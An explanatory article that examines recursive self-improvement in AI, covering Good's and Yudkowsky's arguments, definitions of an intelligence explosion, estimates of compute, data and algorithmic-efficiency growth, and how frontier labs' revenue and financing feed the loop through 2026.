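# How AI helps build the next AI: the inputs, the feedback loop and the evidence on its speed

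## What the feedback loop is

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help design more capable AI systems, which can then contribute more to the design of their own successors. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable current models, known as frontier models. Their staff now hand part of that work to their existing models, so progress in AI feeds back into itself. If the feedback is weak, models will improve about as fast as companies can add staff, chips and electricity, but if it is strong, they could improve much faster. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, two researchers say they study the subject to forecast what AI will be able to do and to know whether to expect an acceleration.

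### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They could then school this machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. This would lead to an explosive development in science, far faster than any before it. Good guessed this would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

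Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument more tightly. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

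The first three steps are hard to fault. If people managed to design the first such machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it. But step 4 doesn't follow without a premise about how quickly the improvements come. A machine could outdo every human designer while each further improvement took more work than the last one had saved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some other input holds up the process.

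### From Yudkowsky to the AI companies

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear but credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it in work from 2001 and 2008. He used it narrowly, and in a December 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he described the recursion as beginning when an AI rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. For example, programmers might ask an AI to write a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve memories. If it succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and bring an improved mind to the next problem. The people who invented farming and science never redesigned their own brains in this way.

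Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who spends the $10 that a bond pays each year has received $30 after three years, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. He expected self-improvement to "either flatline or blow up" rather than grow so smoothly, and he gave two examples of flatlining. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed up its own code once, perhaps by 50 percent, and then has nothing left to gain. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, used the better rules to make a few further revisions and then stopped improving. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky, replied that one can describe almost any new thing either as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar. He pointed to past cases in which one kind of growth opened the way to others,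 and asked why this case was different.

Current practice looks quite different from Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that edits itself. Models mostly contribute by writing code and running experiments for a company, which then trains a new model. The steady gains of recent years do not refute his forecast, because it concerned AI good enough to drive its own improvement. He expected people to drive that improvement until then.

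The term "recursive self-improvement" has come to be used more loosely. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) already surveyed several types of self-improving software. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark keep the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, a point they say the company has not reached. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it, in an account of Anthropic's research plans, to AI that merely helps to speed up AI research. Fortune (2026) writes of models that build the next generation "with little human intervention", while Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* uses the term for work at OpenAI in which humans still set the priorities and assess the results.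 Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it most broadly, for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to humans doing none, and includes cases where the gains fizzle out. A headline about recursive self-improvement may therefore refer to AI that builds its successor on its own or to AI that only helps human researchers work faster.

### Four things that share the name

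Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between feedback, the full automation of research, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion, because people often argue as if each one causes the next.

Feedback exists when a system's output later becomes an input to it. Nearly every technology has feedback in this sense. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design computers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes some observers who see the use of AI for AI research as the early stages of Good's loop, and others who see it as closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Feedback would be present in either case, so its existence doesn't show which group is right.

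Full automation means that AI systems could, by themselves and at no greater cost, make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. A company might still employ people because of regulation or habits that are slow to change. AI can also help a great deal without reaching full automation. Anthropic reports that its Claude models match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. It also says that more computing power and data might not produce such judgement. The tasks left to humans then limit the overall speed, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If AI instantly does the work that used to fill 80 percent of researchers' time, the whole job goes only five times faster.

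Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing hardware. Full automation does not guarantee it, because software improvements can get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. In a hypothetical laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and no human researchers, AI researchers take 12 months to find software improvements that let the same chips run twice as many of them. If each further doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If each takes only one and a half times as much research, the next two take nine months and just under seven, and progress accelerates. Full automation is not necessary either, since progress could start to accelerate while people still did some of the work, provided that their part did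 not hold up the rest.

An intelligence explosion is, loosely, a very rapid and self-driven rise in AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. The accelerating laboratory appears to meet it. Its doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, which add up to 48 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord explains why no real laboratory would complete infinitely many doublings. Each trip round the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time, because someone or something has to design, train and test the next system. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential if the gains per trip kept increasing, so Ord treats very fast growth that never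 reaches infinity as the normal case.

Even under the loose definition, an explosion might not happen. Acceleration can start from a slow pace, and it can end early if some input runs short, leaving only a brief speedup. Toner and colleagues likewise say that automation could lead to an explosion if no persistent bottleneck emerged. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that such scenarios were possible but disagreed widely about how likely they were.

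### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A new model starts with ideas, such as a different network design, a better mix of data or a change in the training procedure. Researchers first test these ideas, usually on small models, because a full-sized run is too expensive to use on an untested idea. The company then does a large training run, in which the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Further training makes the model usable. A Belfer Center primer describes one step, instruction tuning, in which the model learns to follow instructions from many examples of tasks and correct responses. Another step is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a high score on practice tasks. Finally, staff test the model's abilities and dangers, and use the results to help choose what to try next.

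Toner and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of employee. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs, assemble datasets and build simulated environments for training models. The jobs overlap, but the distinction helps in judging claims about automation, because a system could do most of the engineering while people still choose the experiments.

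All these stages use computing power, or "compute", and a company has to divide its supply. Training compute is used to train a model. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test ideas but don't produce the final model. Inference compute runs existing models, whether they answer customers or work as researchers. An AI researcher needs inference compute to come up with an idea and experimental compute to test it, so a company can have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

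### Measuring progress

A handful of quantities recur in the evidence on the loop. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | How little training compute a given capability requires | If the requirement falls from 300 units to 100, efficiency has tripled |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time | A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of all two-hour tasks |
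| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A single score for capability, built from many benchmarks, or standard tests | A model at 155 stands five points above a model at 150 |
| Elasticity | The percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent | If 1 percent more researchers make 0.4 percent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.4 |
| Research effort | The combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute | Doubling all three doubles the effort |
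| Return to research | Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort | If efficiency grows by 30 percent while effort grows by 20 percent, the return is 1.5 |
| Uplift | How many times more a researcher or laboratory gets done with AI than without it | Three weeks' work in one week is an uplift of 3 |

Cunningham and colleagues give a real example of improving algorithmic efficiency. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 per year. GPT-2 is a modest target, and they note that a fuller account would also consider more practical abilities and how efficiency gains vary with the size of the training run.

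Time horizons on software tasks have also grown quickly. Anthropic cites about four minutes for its Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. These figures measure how long a person would need for the tasks, not how long the model runs, and a model with a twelve-hour horizon still fails about half of twelve-hour tasks.

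A subtler difficulty with the ECI is that whether AI progress is "accelerating" can depend on the scale. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has shown that one scale of intelligence is the correct one.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

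Two loops connect these quantities. In the inner loop, which stays within AI research, AI systems find better ways to train models, which raises algorithmic efficiency. The company then gets a more capable model from the same chips, and that model is better at research. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. For example, if 1 percent more efficiency brings 0.5 percent more capability, and 1 percent more capability brings 0.6 percent more improvements, then 1 percent more efficiency brings only 0.3 percent more improvements by this route. Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on the total strength of the feedback.

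The outer loop passes through the economy. Customers pay for what AI can do, and investors pay for what they expect it to do. Companies spend the money on chips, power, data and staff to make more capable models, which bring in more money. This money can also help the inner loop, since a laboratory with more ideas than it can test may be able to buy the compute it lacks for experiments. But the outer loop depends on AI being broadly useful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI might become much better at the narrow task of optimising AI without becoming much better at the work customers pay for, in which case the inner loop could speed up with little change in the outer one.

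Whether acceleration can sustain itself with staff and hardware held fixed depends only on the inner loop. Fast progress is weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because a company that doubled its stock of chips every year could improve its models quickly without any help from AI.

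## How electricity, chips, data and people become a more capable model

A company can make a more capable model by using more chips, electricity, data and skilled staff, or by developing more efficient algorithms that get more out of the same inputs. These two routes overlap because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### Chips and electricity

Chips are the input that outsiders can measure best. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry's growth, that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The compute used in training runs has grown faster, rising four- to fivefold a year since 2010, although there is little reliable data on models released after 2024.

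For a while, training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips, because a company can give a run more of its hardware, train for longer, or buy a larger share of the world's chips. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone already used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company started with an eighth of the world's AI compute and expanded its own fivefold a year while the total grew 3.3-fold a year, it would need every AI chip in the world after five years. Continuing at that rate would then require faster chip production. Epoch AI thinks this would take dramatic economic changes, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

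Individual companies' spending on computing power has risen steeply. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A laboratory can also gain computing power suddenly, without any new construction, by renting it from another company. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, leases some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

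All these chips need electricity. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips. Demand for electricity can grow more slowly than computing power if newer chips do more arithmetic per unit of energy. For example, if computing power grew 3.3-fold in a year and the average chip became 1.5 times as efficient, data centres would need 2.2 times as much electricity. That is still a large increase for one year, since power stations and grid connections usually take several years to build.

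Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in a single year, so opposition has so far slowed the industry only slightly.

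### Data

Data is the most poorly measured input. Laboratories do not publish what they spend on it, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any outside estimates, so nobody can give a growth rate for data as they can for chips.

The limits on the supply of training data depend on the stage of training. In pretraining, the large run in which a model learns to predict text, a laboratory relies heavily on what people have already written. It can filter that text better, such as by removing duplicates, but it appears able to make that gain only once. Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks that a computer can score. The laboratory can pay people to build more of these tasks, and its own models may be able to help, so the supply can grow with the budget.

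Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data. If so, efficiency gains could slow once good data became hard to get. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues were more hopeful in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), arguing that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data, because the model learns more from each page. A data shortage would then matter less every year. The disagreement is partly about labels, since a better data filter improves both the method and the data. But it matters for forecasts, because one-off gains from filtering can't continue at the same rate.

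### Researchers and engineers

Cunningham and colleagues report another Epoch AI estimate, that total staff at the frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. This counts all employees, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

Hiring twice as many researchers also produces less than twice as many discoveries, because researchers who work in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work. Numbers can't always make up for ability either. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard economic model of research treats a large enough group of weak researchers as a substitute for any strong one. The model therefore implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli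 finds this implausible. If he is right, a laboratory that triples its staff without finding more people of Radford's calibre increases its research ability by much less than a factor of three.

Staff now cost less than chips. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports of the company's projections. It put total expenses at about $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else.

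### How a laboratory divides its computing power

Only a small part of research compute goes into final training runs, the ones that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. Epoch AI took the total from press reports and made its own estimates of the training costs for models that OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025.

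The 90 percent in this result includes experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. People often summarise it all as experiments, which is a little loose.

An estimate for one company in one year could have been a fluke, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked it against two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had to disclose their research compute spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided the number of operations in each run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly cost of renting the chip. Chips never reach their theoretical peak speed, so they assumed 15 to 35 percent of that speed for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning.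 They assumed a rental cost of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain. It depends heavily on the company's video model Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. The table also compares spending, not computing operations. Chips used for experiments sit idle more often, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computing than of spending. None of this changes the main result that final runs account for a minority of spending at all three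 companies.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn what works from others. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai, which is also behind, has a share close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right.

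The share of compute that goes to final training runs may have fallen further since 2024. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet the company used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. The size of a company's latest training run has therefore become a poor guide to how much compute it uses for research.

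Part of the rest now goes to AI systems that do research themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic's own figures for 13 to 20 July 2026 put AI-driven research at about 12 percent of its research and development compute and safety work at about 6 percent, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A single week may not be typical, but these are among the few such figures a frontier company has released.

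OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but it has not said what the share is. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. If it ended near Anthropic's 12 percent, it started at about 0.12 percent. The increase is real, but much of the reason the multiple is so large is that the share started so small.

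### How efficiency multiplies hardware

The gains from better algorithms and more chips multiply. If a laboratory uses four times as much training compute as it did a year ago, and its methods now need only a third as much compute for the same result, the new model is as good as one trained with the old methods on 12 times last year's compute. Researchers call this product effective compute. At the same rates, effective compute would grow 144-fold in two years, a factor of 16 from hardware multiplied by a factor of nine from algorithms.

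Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much capability this adds. Every tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If efficiency gains help as much as equal hardware gains, a 12-fold increase in effective compute should add about 16 points, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

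Some efficiency gains came from simple corrections. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data. Another came in 2022, when researchers worked out the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Each such discovery can be made only once, and he expects further ones to take more effort.

### Threefold, sixfold or tenfold

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it much as economists estimate productivity. They measure how much models have improved, work out how much of that improvement extra training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms.

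The leading estimates differ mainly in what they count as improvement:

- **About threefold a year.** Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at pretraining, where the test is how well a model predicts text.
- **About 3.5-fold.** Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (2025), started from the growing length of the tasks that models can complete and separated the part due to compute from the part due to software.
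- **About sixfold.** Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put many benchmarks on the common scale that underlies the ECI.
- **About tenfold.** Anson Ho, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), made an estimate for the whole process of building a model, including the training that follows pretraining.

A wider scope should give a higher number, since it includes improvements that a test of text prediction would miss. But scope can't be the whole explanation, because the 3.5-fold estimate also covers the whole process and is much closer to three than to ten.

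Uncertainty about compute is probably one reason estimates of algorithmic progress are uncertain. Suppose that in one year models improve as much as they would have with 12 times the compute. If training compute actually grew fourfold, algorithmic efficiency must have tripled. If compute only doubled, efficiency grew sixfold, and if compute grew by a fifth, efficiency grew tenfold. Overestimating compute growth by some factor therefore means underestimating efficiency growth by the same factor, and vice versa. Since 2024, outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute frontier models used.

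There may also be no single rate of efficiency improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) that the gains depend on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues report that paper's pretraining figures as 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for runs at the frontier. Over five years, efficiency would grow about eightfold at the lower rate and almost a hundredfold at the higher one.

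Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. In a "mixture of experts" design, each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The design might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations only 1.1 times as efficient as it would otherwise be, but a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A researcher who tested the design on a small model would see almost no benefit.

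If all progress were like this, the simple multiplication of hardware by efficiency would break down. Cunningham and colleagues show how with an extreme case. Let *T* be training compute and *A* the quality of the algorithms. The usual formula for capability is

C = A × T

They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of the two. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 200 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to take advantage of it. If *T* then also rises to 200, capability jumps to 40,000. In a world like that, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop benefiting from its own discoveries.

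The historical pattern doesn't prove that the real world works this way. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them. Davidson adds that the distortion depends on the period over which a company measures its progress. Training runs grow enormously over a decade, so an estimate for the whole period mixes gains from better methods with gains from scale, but runs hardly grow over a few months. He guesses that AI companies measure at intervals of a few months, which would keep the distortion small, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

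This measurement problem matters for predicting whether software improvements alone could keep AI progress accelerating. Tadepalli built a model of that question and ran it many times with different plausible values for each quantity. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other quantities together.

### Kaplan's account

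Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan says public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

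Kaplan's claim fits some outside estimates better than others. Algorithms contribute more than hardware only if efficiency grows faster than training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency gains of sixfold or tenfold a year would support his claim, while threefold gains would leave hardware slightly ahead. Anthropic's training compute may have grown more slowly than that, however, in which case threefold gains could be enough. Kaplan also complains that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute, but this would have made them underestimate algorithmic progress only if the factor by which they overstated compute grew over time. If that factor stayed the same, their estimate of compute growth would still be correct.

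Kaplan's data also show that tests of text prediction can miss large differences in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3. These differences came from reinforcement learning. The comparison between companies is rough, because they measure pretraining on different text and the index scores came from different test settings. Not all of the improvement can be credited to better algorithms, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

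Anthropic may not be typical. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

Compute still matters, and Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. By Denain and Wu's method, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million if chips ran at 25 percent of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour each. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently and could multiply that cost several times. Even at five times the price, the run would cost only about a ninth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.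 Much of the rest went to serving customers, but some paid for the experiments in which researchers found the better algorithms.

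## How capability pays for more inputs

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and spent almost $10 billion on computing power. This is an example of the outer loop, or money loop, in which income from one model pays for the chips behind the next. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the revenue figures from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

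### How long each step takes

Income can respond to a better model within weeks, because a company can change its prices overnight and customers who pay by usage can switch models almost as quickly. The price of computing power can also move fast. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting an AI chip used to fall by about 30 percent a year, but rose 30 percent in four months in early 2026. He thought demand for new coding agents might explain the rise, but that the rise could also be temporary.

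Raising money from investors takes months. Anthropic closed one funding round in February 2026 and another in May, then went public in November.

Turning the money into computing power is usually the slowest step. A laboratory can rent some capacity within months. According to inter.capital, an investment site, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, and either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing power, which it said costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. New chips take longer to arrive. Broadcom agreed in April 2026 to supply Anthropic with Google's AI chips between 2027 and 2031. Getting a power connection for a new data centre may also take several years, and training and testing a model on the new chips takes further months.

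One cycle of the loop can therefore take less than a year if a laboratory finds spare capacity to rent, but several years if someone has to build it. Because building takes so long, companies have to order chips long before they know what customers will pay. Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that falls due before September 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic will owe this money even if its revenue is lower than expected.

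### How fast revenue is growing

By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up that pace once it had little market share left to take from OpenAI.

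Its later results suggest that it could not. The table shows Anthropic's quarterly figures for 2026, with the first quarter calculated from the half-year totals.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | not available | $1.7 billion loss |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion profit |
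| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

Growth of 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6-fold in a year. Another measure, the run rate, projects revenue from a recent period over 12 months. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May and had reached $81 billion by the time of a November filing, a pace that would roughly triple it in a year. The company warned in the same filing that growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

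OpenAI's growth has slowed more abruptly. Its revenue grew about 50 percent between the second and third quarters, but its run rate then stayed near $50 billion for two months, about 20 percent below the company's target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) both relay a Wall Street Journal report that attributes at least part of the slowdown to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. GPT-6.2 came out only in November, so it can't explain the whole plateau. But the episode fits the first step of the loop, in which income depends on capability, and suggests that a company's income also depends on how its models compare with its rivals' models. One early tester did not recommend GPT-6.2 over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, and a customer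 who switches for that reason moves money between laboratories without adding to the industry's total.

### Revenue, share sales and debt

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs, which included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme. The company also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, but most of it came from accounting charges linked to its rising valuation. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI labs' budgets depended mainly on investors' expectations, but that no longer describes Anthropic well.

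Anthropic needs investors mainly to grow. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion, partly to buy more computing power. It raised another $81 billion when it went public in November. Together, the two share sales raised about twice the payments due on its commitments before September 2027. By early December its shares were 45 percent above the offer price, which should make it cheaper to raise more.

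OpenAI depends on investors to cover its running costs. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. Even a full quarter of revenue at its $50 billion annual run rate would have covered less than half of its costs. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. However, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at this year's rate if all of it were cash.

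AI laboratories rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, so much of the borrowing that pays for it doesn't appear in the laboratories' own accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, found that five big cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their yearly capital spending from roughly $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts put it above $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the companies' cash from operations for the first time. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). If they spent all of that money on data centres and equipment, it would cover a little over a third of the $800 billion.

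Large cloud companies also borrow indirectly. For example, investors can set up a separate company, known as a special-purpose vehicle, which takes out loans to build a data centre. A cloud company agrees to rent the building and may guarantee the loans, which can stay off its balance sheet. The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

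Much of the money goes to the chipmaker Nvidia. It reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, according to the news agency Xinhua. Nvidia has many other customers, but this spending on chips is roughly four times what Anthropic and OpenAI together earn in a quarter.

### The strength of the money loop

Cunningham and colleagues give each step of the money loop an elasticity, written as a "response" in the formula below. "Income" in their model can mean a country's GDP, a company's revenue or its whole budget, including money from investors. For money spent on training compute and data, the strength of the loop is

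(response of income to capability) × (response of capability to training compute + response of capability to data)

They assume that purchases of compute and data rise in proportion to income.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent more capability brings in 0.8 percent more income, 1 percent more training compute adds 0.5 percent to capability, and 1 percent more data adds 0.2 percent. The strength of the loop is then 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.56. If researchers find a method that makes models 10 percent more capable, income rises by 8 percent. The company buys 8 percent more compute and data, which make its models another 5.6 percent more capable. The next two rounds add 3.1 percent and 1.8 percent. The gains keep shrinking, and the total approaches 23 percent, more than double the original 10. If 1 percent more capability brought in 1.5 percent more income instead, the strength would be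 1.05, and each round would add more than the last.

Money also buys computing power for research. Suppose 1 percent more research computing power eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 0.4 percent, and 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent. This route then contributes 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, which brings the total for the money routes to 0.72. In the model, progress accelerates if the money routes and the inner loop have a combined strength above 1. With these values, the inner loop would need a strength above 0.28, compared with above 1 without the money. That acceleration would not count as self-sustaining, because it would depend on a growing stock of chips.

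Cunningham and colleagues leave the real values for future work, but the growth rates allow a rough guess. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, or about 3.6 doublings. They cite an estimate that laboratory revenue has grown about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings. Revenue has then doubled about 0.44 times for each doubling of effective compute, so the training-compute part of the loop is about 0.44. Anthropic's earlier tenfold growth would give 0.93, almost enough for acceleration through this route alone. But Anthropic won some of that revenue from OpenAI, and the industry as a whole cannot grow that way. Both figures also include some revenue growth that would have come without better models, as customers learned to use the ones they had.

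Rising chip prices weaken the feedback loop. If a laboratory doubles its spending while the price of renting chips rises 30 percent, it gets only 54 percent more computing power.

### Circular financing

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls the financing behind the loop "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others.

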